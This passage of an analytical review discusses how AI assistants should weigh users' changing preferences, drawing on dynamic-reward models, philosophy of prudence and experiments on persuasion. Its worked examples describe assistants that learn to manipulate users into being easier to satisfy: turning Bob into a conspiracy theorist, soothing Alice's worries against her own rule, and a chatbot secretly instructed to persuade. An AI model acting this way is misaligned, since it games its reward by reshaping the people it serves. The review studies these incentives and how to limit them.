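| Acts on the recorded preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to a new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The annotators clearly didn't want the assistant to act on a doubtful preference, but they disagreed about what it should do instead. Even when new evidence had replaced the preference, only about a quarter chose the reply that simply switched to the new one. But they were reading other people's conversations, and might be less patient if their own assistant kept asking them questions.

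The eight models in the study mostly acted on the recorded preference, whatever its status. This was the main strategy in 83% of replies when the preference was settled, 59% when it was in doubt and 52% when new evidence had replaced it. Giving the models the correct preference history made almost no difference. When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, they followed it 95% of the time, so they could ask the user but seldom did so without instruction. Training that rewarded the models when their internal choice of strategy matched the annotators' choice raised the share of suitable replies from 55.5% to 65.5%.

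An event can make it worth asking a user about a preference even if the preference probably hasn't changed. Suppose that before Ana's night shifts, the assistant was 95% sure she wanted detail about mortgages. An 8% chance that the shifts changed her preference lowers this to about 88%. With the rewards we assumed for her earlier, asking is better than sending the long answer whenever the probability is below 90%, so the assistant should ask. The margin is small and depends on those invented numbers.

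Wrongly inferring that a user wants brevity can also do more harm than wrongly inferring that they want detail. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. In every model, adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out a critical point, from 4–16% across the models to 12–64%. In 78–96% of those cases, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing. If the assistant wrongly infers that Ana wants brevity, she may never learn about the early-repayment charge, whereas if it wrongly infers that she wants detail, she can see that the answer is too long and say so.

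Models also make such inferences from very little evidence. In Cahyono's test, users remarked in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this as a general trait in 78 to 100% of cases. Four of the five models then left out critical points more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Much of this increase may come from simply having had an earlier chat, because only one model showed a clear increase compared with the same chat without the remark. Short answers don't have to leave out critical points, since one model kept a vital safety warning in a 23-word answer.

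An assistant should infer a change when an event makes it nearly certain, or when a mistake would do little harm and be easy for the user to notice. If a user with a broken leg asks how to get to a meeting, the assistant should suggest a taxi or a lift without asking whether they still want to cycle. When an event only suggests a change and a wrong guess could hide something important, the assistant should ask.

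Ana's night shifts belong in the second group. In April, nothing she had asked depended on how much detail she wanted, so the assistant could keep the January note, mark it as uncertain and say nothing. Her mortgage question in May is a good time to ask whether her preference has changed. To avoid making her wait, the assistant can instead send the short answer, including the early-repayment charge, and offer the full explanation.

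## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Suppose the assistant's record S_t always matched Ana's actual state u_t, and the assistant also knew how each answer would affect her later. The persona-consistency objective still wouldn't determine what the assistant should do, because Ana rates the same answer about mortgages differently when she is tired and when she is rested. The record would contain both ratings but wouldn't specify which one to follow.

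Which of a person's preferences should count may matter little for one answer about mortgages, but it matters much more when an assistant advises her for years and she comes to approve of things she would once have rejected.

### A model in which the person changes

A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step, the decision-maker is in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward. The next situation depends only on the present one and the action, and may involve chance. One fixed function determines all the rewards, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

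Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- the possible situations x
- the possible states u of the person, which can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences
- the possible actions r of the assistant
- the probabilities p(x_{t+1}, u_{t+1} | x_t, u_t, r_t), which describe how the situation and the person change after each action
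- a reward function R(x, r; u) for each state u.

The probabilities can represent how the assistant's action changes the person, and the reward functions can give one action several ratings, such as Ana's rating when she is tired and her rating when she is rested.

A policy is optimal with respect to a state if it has the highest expected total rating when we use that state's ratings at every step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every state the person could reach. If one policy is optimal for all of them, we don't need to decide which state's ratings count. Otherwise, someone has to decide, because the model doesn't specify which ratings to use.

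### How adding up ratings favours changing Bob

Their main example is Bob, an invented user of an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him the theories and his usual self if it did nothing.

| What the system does | Usual Bob's rating | Conspiracy theorist Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
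| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Usual Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while Bob the believer wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. The optimal policies under these two sets of preferences are opposites, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, where Bob rates each step using the preferences he has at that step. If the system does nothing for H steps, the total is 10H. If it always shows conspiracy theories, the first step scores −100 because usual Bob rates it, and each later step scores 100 because Bob is by then a believer. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1).

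| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because his repeated approval afterwards outweighs his one objection at the start. This can happen without any designer intending it.

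A defender of the sum could accept the result. If the ratings are correct, Bob has one bad step followed by many very good ones, so perhaps the change is good for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that using the sum requires two disputed assumptions: that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that we can compare the ratings a person gives in different states. Usual Bob could try to block the change by objecting more strongly, say with a rating of −100 times the number of steps, but Bob the believer could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

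Another of their examples shows the flaw in comparing ratings this way more clearly. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the ordinary state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the influenced state. The person prefers inaction in both states, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, inaction gives a total of 15, whereas influencing the person twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The sum favours influence because the ratings are higher in the influenced state, even though the person never wants to be influenced. Real ratings could easily have this flaw. If Ana gives everything higher marks when she is in a good mood, those marks don't show that the answers were more useful to her.

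### Five rules for whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, three of which mainly limit the system's influence or its foresight. The other five use the same sum but take the ratings from different states. Here u_0 is the person's state at the start, u_H is the state at the end, u* is a state the designer chooses as the standard, and p₀ gives the probabilities of the person's states if the system did nothing.

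To compare the rules, we also need an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10.

| Rule | What it maximises | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek |
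|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(x_t, r_t; u_t) | becomes a conspiracy theorist | is left alone |
| Final reward | Σ R(x_t, r_t; u_H) | becomes a conspiracy theorist | writes poetry until just before the end |
| Initial reward | Σ R(x_t, r_t; u_0) | stays as he was at the start | becomes an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ_t Σ_u p₀(u_t = u) R(x_t, r_t; u) | stays his usual self | becomes an unhappy poet |
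| Privileged reward | Σ R(x_t, r_t; u*) | depends on u* | depends on u* |

The real-time rule is the sum we just applied to Bob. It is appealing because the person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it. The rule works well for Derek, because his unhappiness as a poet counts at every step, but badly for Bob, because it cannot discount approval that the system itself produced.

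The reason for using the final state is that people often judge better in hindsight. A student may resent a demanding teacher in March and be grateful in July. But a system that follows this rule can change a person into someone who will approve of what it did. Changing Bob scores higher even over a single step, because Bob the believer then gives that step 100, while usual Bob would have given inaction 10. For Derek, the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last. He then presumably recovers his old ambition and approves of the years of writing that he hated at the time.

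If only a person's initial preferences count, the system seems to have no reason to change them, since doing so can't improve the score. This protects Bob if he starts as his usual self, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one and turns him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will ask it to continue.

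Lock-in can affect harmless tastes too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which the player can deliver onions or plates and comes to enjoy whichever task he does. At first he cares only about plates. A robot that serves this initial preference has a reason to stop him from picking up an onion, because delivering one would move his preference halfway towards onions. Stopping him would prevent him from discovering something he might enjoy.

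Derek's case shows that using the initial rule can also lead a system to change people. To give him the life he wants out of ambition, the system has to make him a poet, and once he is a poet he no longer wants that life. His new preference doesn't count under the rule, because every later step is rated by his initial preferences.

The natural-shift rule accounts for how people change without AI by using the states they would have passed through if the system had done nothing. If Bob started as a believer but would have lost interest by himself, the rule would take that change into account. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the rule judges his life as a poet by the ratings he would have given without ever living as one. It also gives no weight to tastes that someone acquires only with help, although a good tutor might be valuable precisely because they help people acquire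 such tastes. To apply the rule, a developer would also have to estimate how Ana would have changed without her assistant, which nobody can observe.

The privileged rule lets us pick the state we trust most. For Bob, that is presumably his usual state. Some philosophers have proposed an ideal state instead, such as being fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody is ever in that state to give ratings. Even a good choice of u* can have odd results. For example, the best way to satisfy Derek's ambition is to turn him into someone who no longer has it.

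A more practical version of this idea is to ask why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral judgments vary over time, distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Someone's later decisions should count if they reflect better-formed preferences, but the earlier ones may be a better guide if the person has stopped considering all the information. This is sensible, but the ratings alone don't show why a preference changed.

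When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but when she is energetic, she wants the nudges. Carroll and colleagues gave her problem the same numbers as Bob's, with tired Diana corresponding to usual Bob and energetic Diana to Bob the believer. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the numbers can recommend both.

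A model that leaves out the difference between exercise and conspiracy theories is arguably incomplete. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant for a system that has to deal with every kind of situation. Someone would still have to decide that this difference matters.

Developers may choose one of these rules unintentionally when they decide when to ask for feedback. Suppose they train an assistant to maximise users' total ratings over long conversations. If users rate every reply as they read it, the training resembles the real-time rule. If they rate the conversation once, at the end, it resembles the final rule. If they describe their preferences beforehand and the developers then train the assistant on simulated conversations, it resembles the initial rule. These correspondences are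 loose, especially when the raters aren't the users.

### Where persona consistency fits

If the record is perfect and the best-fitting answer is the one with the highest reward, the persona-consistency objective is to choose, at each step, the r_t that maximises R(x_t, r_t; u_t). It uses ratings from the same states as the real-time rule but doesn't add in the ratings from later steps. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of objective myopic and point out that the usual training of language models, which scores one reply at a time, can also be seen as myopic.

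Such an assistant would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because usual Bob gives that −100 and the later gains don't count. But if a friend had already persuaded him, the assistant would show him conspiracy theories at every step, because that is what he now wants. It would also encourage Derek to write, since he wants to be a poet when he asks and his later unhappiness doesn't count. It would send Ana six lines whenever she was tired, whatever she thought of them the next day.

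One argument for serving the present user is that the assistant doesn't need to predict how she will change or decide which version of her is wiser. But always favoring her present state is still a choice between her states, and Liu and colleagues, who proposed this objective, give no argument for that choice.

### Past desires and present aims

Philosophers have discussed the same choice for people who decide for themselves. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares two theories of what a person has most reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, it is whatever would be best for that person's life as a whole, with every part weighted equally. Part of the theory's appeal is that it rules out the obvious mistake of postponing a pain even though the delay will make it much worse (Parfit, 1984, *Rationality and Time*). If we measure people's interests by their desires, this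 theory implies that Ana has most reason to do what best fulfils all the desires of her whole life. According to the simplest form of the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do what best fulfils the desires she has now.

Parfit objects that the self-interest theory is "incompletely relative" because it allows Ana to give special weight to herself but not to the present. When she decides what to do, she asks "What shall I do now?", and he argues that "I" and "now" should get the same treatment. If something can be a reason for Ana but not for Ben, it can also be a reason for her at one time but not at another. So her wish for detail in January could have given her a reason then, even if it gives her none in June.

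If we applied the present-aim theory to assistants, a preference would lose its authority as soon as the user replaced it. Carroll and colleagues compare the theory to the initial rule, but add that the system may have to replan at every step, so that the present state always counts as the initial one. Replanning would avoid most of the lock-in. It wouldn't help Bob once he had become a believer, unless we adopted what Parfit calls the critical version of the theory, which excludes irrational desires. We would then have to decide whether Bob's desires are irrational.

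The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to Parfit's treatment of the person over time. She argues that to decide anything, you have to see yourself as one agent, with some principle for choosing among your desires. This unity is a practical necessity for anyone who deliberates, and it doesn't depend on a deep fact about personal identity. For example, it makes little sense to sign a mortgage unless you regard the person who will be repaying it in twenty years as yourself.

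A defender of the present-aim theory can agree that people need such unity. A person's present aims can include concern for their own future, and Parfit describes a version of the theory that requires people to care equally about every part of their lives where self-interest is at stake. But the theory rejects the claim that self-interest must always come first. Ana may care more about her sister than about her own comfort without being irrational.

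### Judging a life by the person who leads it

When a choice will change what we want, our current desires may seem a poor guide. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single, so she will wish she had chosen differently either way. Bykvist argues that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant.

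Suppose that, if she married, she would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8. If she stayed single, she would rate single life at 3 and marriage at 7. The 8 and the 7 are ratings of lives she would not be leading, so we ignore them. That leaves 6 for marriage and 3 for single life, so she should marry, although she will sometimes wish she hadn't.

On the same reasoning, Bob should become a conspiracy theorist, since he would give that life 100 per step and his present life only 10. Carroll and colleagues object that this approach requires us to trust the future self's judgment, which may be unreliable if someone has manipulated that self. One possible reply is that Bykvist's theory is about prudence, or what is good for the person who chooses. Becoming a conspiracy theorist might be good for Bob in this sense, but it could still be wrong to make him one by feeding him falsehoods. If so,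 an assistant that uses the theory would also need a rule about which ways of influencing people are allowed.

The approach also has to compare ratings from two different lives, and it may face a deeper problem. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that if our preferences and desires vary from one possible life to another, we risk incoherence by holding both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us.

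### When people can't know what they will value

These comparisons assume that the person can predict the ratings. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't do this for some choices. People who have never had a child can't know what it will be like for them, and having one may change what they care about. They therefore can't work out the value of parenthood in advance, either by their present standards or by the ones they might acquire. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

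The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing your future values is one more kind of uncertainty, which decision theory can handle. If you think there is a 70% chance that you would rate parenthood at 9 and a 30% chance that you would rate it at 2, its expected value is 6.9. You can estimate these probabilities from the experience of other parents. Paul answers that choosing this way would not be authentic, because you would be relying on facts about other people instead of your own point of view.

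Companies with many users could supply such facts. An assistant might tell Ana that most people who start working nights come to want shorter answers within three months. That could help her plan and would leave the decision to her. If the assistant used the same figure to change its answers without telling her, Paul's objection would be much stronger.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the manuscript of a book published in 2019, sets out a rule for such decisions. He had been wondering for over a decade whether to adopt a child, and he knew that fatherhood might make him value time with the child above time with friends. He proposes that we choose by a weighted average of the values of our past, present and future selves. If U_i(o) is the value that self i gives to outcome o, the overall value is

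U(o) = Σ_i w_i U_i(o),

where the weights w_i add up to 1.

One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values self-direction enough that she would find police work frustrating. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

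Suppose, using invented numbers, that Aneri now rates conservation at 7 and police work at 4, and that as a police officer she would rate police work at 7.2. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same and the average is 7. If she chooses police work and her present self has weight w, the weighted average is 4w + 7.2(1 − w), which is higher than 7 only if w is below about 0.06. She should therefore choose conservation unless she gives her present self almost no weight. Bykvist's approach would favour police work if we considered only the years after her values had changed.

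A person's past preferences can count too. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest and decided to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her old ambition doesn't count under the present-aim theory, but it can under Pettigrew's rule, depending on how much weight she gives to her past selves.

It is hard to say where the weights should come from. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person sets new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Ana might start a savings plan in spring because she gives her retired self a high weight, cancel it in summer because she now gives that self a low one, and pay a fee each time. Pettigrew argues that a person isn't necessarily irrational just because others could exploit such changes. That may be right about people, but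 a user could reasonably complain about an assistant that kept reversing its plans.

They also suspect double counting. Usual Bob's rating of −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future Bob who believes in conspiracies. If so, giving that future self a separate weight would count the same attitude twice. Pettigrew distinguishes local values, which are what a person cares about at one time, from global values, which combine the local ones. This distinction would solve the problem if we could measure local values separately. But when Ana rates an answer, she gives one number, and it's hard to say how much of it reflects concern for her later self.

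### Serving different preferences in turn

A weighted average still produces one decision at a time, but a series of decisions may be able to satisfy different preferences in turn. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) develops this idea, called temporal pluralism, for groups of people. Its example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. No single restaurant suits all five, but over several bookings the assistant can choose restaurants that suit each of them.

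The method has three parts. One function measures how well each friend has done so far, for example by counting the dinners at a restaurant of the type that friend prefers. A filter determines when to check these counts, such as after every ten dinners. Another function combines the counts into a score. In the example, it multiplies them, treating each friend at each check as a separate individual. Multiplying favours an even split. If two friends share ten dinners, a split of five and five scores 25 and a split of nine and one scores 9, whereas adding would give 10 in both cases. To get a high score, a system has to keep track of which friends it has already satisfied.

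Klassen and colleagues write about different people, but we could try treating one person's states in the same way. This would work reasonably well for tired Ana and rested Ana, since both return every week. The assistant could send short answers on some nights and long ones on others, and check each month that neither state had lost out every time. It would work much less well for preferences that someone has given up. A friend who dislikes tonight's restaurant can enjoy next week's, but Blandine's former self won't be there to enjoy a concert. Booking her a rehearsal every other week for the sake of fairness would only give her rehearsals she doesn't want.

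### A request to refuse later requests

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a user called Alice. Because of health problems, she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that request and help her order fast food.

Suppose these are her ratings:

| What the assistant does | Alice when she made the rule | Alice when she asks for fast food |
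|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1 | −2 |
| Orders the food | −6 | 4 |

Under the initial rule, the assistant uses the ratings from when she made her rule, so it refuses. Under the real-time rule, it uses her present ratings for tonight, so it orders the food unless doing so lowers her later ratings too much. If the meal makes her feel unwell tomorrow and she rates that at −3, ordering still comes to 1, which is better than −2 for refusing. Lasting damage to her health could lower enough later ratings to make refusing better. But the real-time rule leaves out her opinion tomorrow of what the assistant did tonight, because it uses only the rating she gives each step at the time, so her regret counts only if it also lowers her rating of tomorrow.

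The persona-consistency objective covers only tonight, so it favours ordering the food if the persona state describes what she wants now. If the persona state also contains her earlier instruction and the answer must satisfy every recorded preference, as Liu and colleagues' text requires, no answer is acceptable.

Neither the initial nor the real-time rule is right in every version of the story. In one version, Alice has a craving after a bad day, which is what she was worried about when she made the rule. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that such reversals are common. When two rewards are far off, people often plan to wait for the later, better one, but they choose the sooner one when it comes within reach. Economists have long studied how people protect themselves against this by making commitments they can't easily break. If the assistant gave in as soon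 as Alice asked, her rule would be useless.

In another version, three months have passed, Alice's doctor says she has recovered, and she wants to eat burgers with her friends again. An assistant that still refused would be holding her to a preference she had given up for good reasons. Her ratings could be the same in both versions, so the assistant would need other evidence, such as the time of day, how long ago she made the rule and whether she gives a reason for dropping it.

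Weights make the disagreement more precise but don't resolve it. If the Alice who made the rule has weight w, ordering is worth −6w + 4(1 − w) and refusing is worth w − 2(1 − w). Ordering is better if w is below 6/13 (about 0.46). If her cravings last an hour a day and weights depend on how long she spends in each state, the assistant should refuse. If she has permanently changed her mind and past selves get little weight, it should order.

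Pettigrew's example of Fernando raises the same question about a larger sum. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity after he retires. He now wants to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The pension scheme can hold him to his decision. Alice's assistant can't really hold her to hers, since she can open a delivery app herself. Its refusal takes away little of her freedom, but it also gives her limited protection.

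As a compromise, the assistant could ask Alice, when she makes the rule, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a delay, so that any cancellation takes effect the next morning. A craving will probably have passed by then, and if she has really changed her mind, the delay affects only one meal. This doesn't remove the conflict completely, because she would judge the length of the delay differently at different times. She might ask for a week on the day she makes the rule, but would prefer no delay on the evening she wants a burger.

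## When the assistant changes the preferences it is judged by

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of Alice's story in which the assistant changes her preferences, instead of choosing between a rule and a craving that it did not cause. Its developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her rule and supports her unhealthy eating, and in the end she is truly satisfied. Judged by her final preferences, the assistant has done well, but the Alice who made the rule might be horrified.

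When an assistant's score depends on the user's later state, the assistant can raise it by serving the user better or by making the user easier to serve. Suppose Ana's assistant learns from her ratings. If better explanations would raise her usual rating from 6 to 8, and getting her used to six-line answers would do the same, training rewards both equally, even if nobody intends the second result.

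### What counts as influence

To say that an assistant changed Ana, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with inaction, a policy under which the system never does anything. Under inaction, each possible sequence of user states u_0, u_1, …, u_{H−1} has some probability, and they call these probabilities the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the user if it changes any of them. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the user.

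Suppose Ana would have a 20% chance of coming to prefer short answers by autumn without the assistant, and a 50% chance with it. The assistant then influences her, whether or not anyone wanted that and whether or not it is good for her. A teacher who gets a pupil interested in chemistry influences the pupil in the same sense. The assistant has an incentive to influence Ana only if every optimal policy changes her states from what they would have been. Even without an incentive, training could produce an optimal policy that changes her.

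Inaction can be hard to define. For an assistant that Ana has used for six months, it could mean that the assistant stops replying today, that it never existed, or that she uses a rival product. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and argue that developers should be especially cautious where they can't define inaction well.

### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't help

Carroll and colleagues prove that the real-time rule, which adds up the ratings a person gives at each moment, often creates an incentive to influence the person. Their Theorem 1 covers a person with two possible states, original and changed. The person reaches the changed state only if the system takes a particular action, can't return from it, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose the system can achieve a higher long-run average rating after the change, by some fixed amount, than the best it can achieve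 without the change. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy changes the person.

As with Bob, the loss from the change is limited, while the gain recurs at every step. The theorem holds whether or not the original self would object. If Ana would rate short answers at 8 once she was used to them, and would never rate long ones above 7, a system that looked far enough ahead would get her used to short answers even though she wants detail now.

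A shorter planning horizon can prevent some kinds of influence. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps, and it has no time to make up any reward it loses while changing someone. But it also ignores harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's rating now and makes the user distrust later recommendations. Suppose Ana would rate an alarming headline about interest rates 8 tonight and a sober one 6, but the alarming one would lower her next rating from 6 to 3. The alarming headline scores higher over one step, 8 to 6, but lower over two, 11 to 12.

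YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon accounts for harms that appear later, but it also gives a system time to change users' preferences slowly and be rewarded for it. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of influence, so no horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

### Three rules meant to limit influence

Changing the horizon can't solve the problem, so the three remaining objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are meant to limit the assistant's influence on the user's preferences or its reasons for influencing them.

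The constrained real-time rule maximises the usual sum of ratings, but only among policies that leave the probabilities of the user's states exactly as they would be if the assistant did nothing. This constraint protects Bob, who would become a conspiracy theorist if the assistant maximised the sum without it, but it also forbids most teaching. For example, the assistant may not give Ana a good explanation of mortgages if it would make her curious about pensions. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the rule allows only inaction.

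The myopic rule maximises only the present rating, as the persona-consistency objective does, so an assistant following it still chooses the alarming headline. The assistant also can't plan anything whose benefits come later, such as a course of lessons that is dull at first.

The third rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence if every possible self accepts the result. A policy π passes if

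EU_u(π) ≥ EU_u(inaction) for every state u the person could reach,

where EU_u is the expected total rating by the standards of state u. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for one state without making it worse for another.

Suppose that if the assistant doesn't answer Ana's mortgage question, she will ring an adviser in the morning.

| What the assistant does | Tired Ana's rating | Rested Ana's rating |
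|---|---|---|
| Sends the short answer | 8 | 3 |
| Sends the long answer | 2 | 9 |
| Sends the short answer and offers the full explanation | 7 | 7 |
| Nothing, so she rings the adviser | 6 | 6 |

Neither plain answer passes, because each is worse than silence for one of her states. Choosing between them at random doesn't help either. Apart from silence, only the short answer with an offer passes, and it is a sensible compromise. Without such a compromise, the assistant would have to stay silent. If Ana had no adviser and rated silence at 0, all three answers would pass, and the rule wouldn't determine which to send.

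Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself, and it is often the only policy that passes. Usual Bob prefers inaction to anything else the system could do, so his ratings alone rule out every alternative. Diana's ratings match his, so the rule never allows her trainer to nudge her. The rule also applies to states that exist only if the system produces them. A self that Ana could become only through months of bad advice could block a useful answer just as her current self can.

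Carroll and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing is the only option that passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories but too strict for one that acts as a fitness trainer.

### Limits on how far an assistant may move someone

Kanwal and Tran see influence as unavoidable and often good. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, lets an assistant change people within limits. It divides preferences into four layers. Ana's short-term want tonight may be a six-line answer, and her instrumental goal is a mortgage she can afford. Her identity might include managing her own money, and her values might include security.

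Their model is similar to Carroll and colleagues', but it also tracks the user's beliefs separately from their preferences and separates the assistant's action from the "interaction structure", such as the buttons and prompts that designers put around the assistant. If Ana comes to prefer short answers because the app has a "too long" button and no "too short" button, the designers caused the change, not the policy the assistant learned.

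The assistant tries to maximise an estimate of the user's well-being over the whole period, but only among policies that meet certain constraints. The first is inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers:

J_coh = Σ_t γ^t D_coh(u_t, c_t) ≤ ε_coh.

Here c_t is the situation together with the user's beliefs about it, and D_coh measures how far the layers disagree about what to choose. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can give less weight to later conflict, and ε_coh is the most conflict allowed. Suppose Ana's short-term want gives the short answer a probability of 90%, while her goal gives the long one 80%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures of disagreement Kanwal and Tran suggest, is then about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten such evenings would add up to 4 without discounting.

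The assistant could lower this total by helping Ana find time to read, or by persuading her to stop caring whether she understands her mortgage. Kanwal and Tran would want her passing wants and practical goals to serve her deeper commitments, but the formula measures only disagreement, not which layer should change.

The second constraint is reflective endorsement:

J_refl = D_refl(ξ; u_T) ≤ ε_refl.

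ξ (xi) is everything that happened from the start to time T, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied the user is with it by the standards of the final state u_T. It is high if the user, looking back, would have preferred a different course that was readily available.

This constraint works well when the assistant has not influenced the user's judgment, and badly when it has. If Ana looks back in December and wishes someone had mentioned the early-repayment charge, her regret counts against the assistant. But Bob the believer is delighted that the system showed him conspiracy theories, so D_refl is zero. Alice, whose worries the assistant has soothed away, is satisfied too. The final-reward rule has the same weakness.

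The result also depends on which T is chosen. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window, but that wouldn't protect Bob, who would approve throughout.

They don't rely on endorsement alone, though. Their third constraint, bounded influence, compares the user's expected state under the assistant's policy π with the expected state under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[u_t], E_π₀[u_t]), with Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

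d is a measure of distance, B is a total budget and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time. The baseline needn't be inaction. For a teaching assistant, it could be a human tutor.

Because the formula compares expected states, it can miss large effects. If an assistant were equally likely to raise or lower Ana's wish for detail by 3 points, her expected wish would stay the same and Δ would be zero. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a half-point shift that Ana welcomes and keeps for twenty weeks uses up 10 points of the budget.

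The fourth constraint, epistemic integrity, requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a user's preferences never grow. It permits Diana's nudges and forbids what happens to Bob. No rule based only on the two users' ratings can do both. Someone has to judge which beliefs are false, and Kanwal and Tran limit the constraint to factual error, excluding moral disagreement. The last constraint, empowerment, requires the assistant to keep more of the user's options open when it is less sure what the user wants. For Ana, that could mean continuing to offer the full explanation.

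Together these constraints are much stronger than endorsement alone. But an assistant could still satisfy them all and slowly change Alice's preferences without saying anything false, by praising her meals and rarely mentioning her health. Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the distance measures, tolerances and baseline, which determine how much of this drift the constraints allow. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

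### What experiments have found

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how easily an assistant changes people in practice. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of these had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

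Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The hidden version had few chances to persuade, since it raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations and never reached 40% of the participants. But even among those it reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068. Participants also rated the persuasive version as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

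The study measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterwards, so we don't know how long it lasted. In a side experiment, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

These results are reassuring about a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to promote one policy, but less so about the circular case. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction, whereas training on users' later approval would favour whatever changed them most effectively. Basic income also rarely comes up in conversation, whereas every answer Ana reads could influence how long she wants answers to be.

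Every conversation also involves a preference for the assistant itself. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

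| Topics | Would choose AI: before, after | Would choose a human: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

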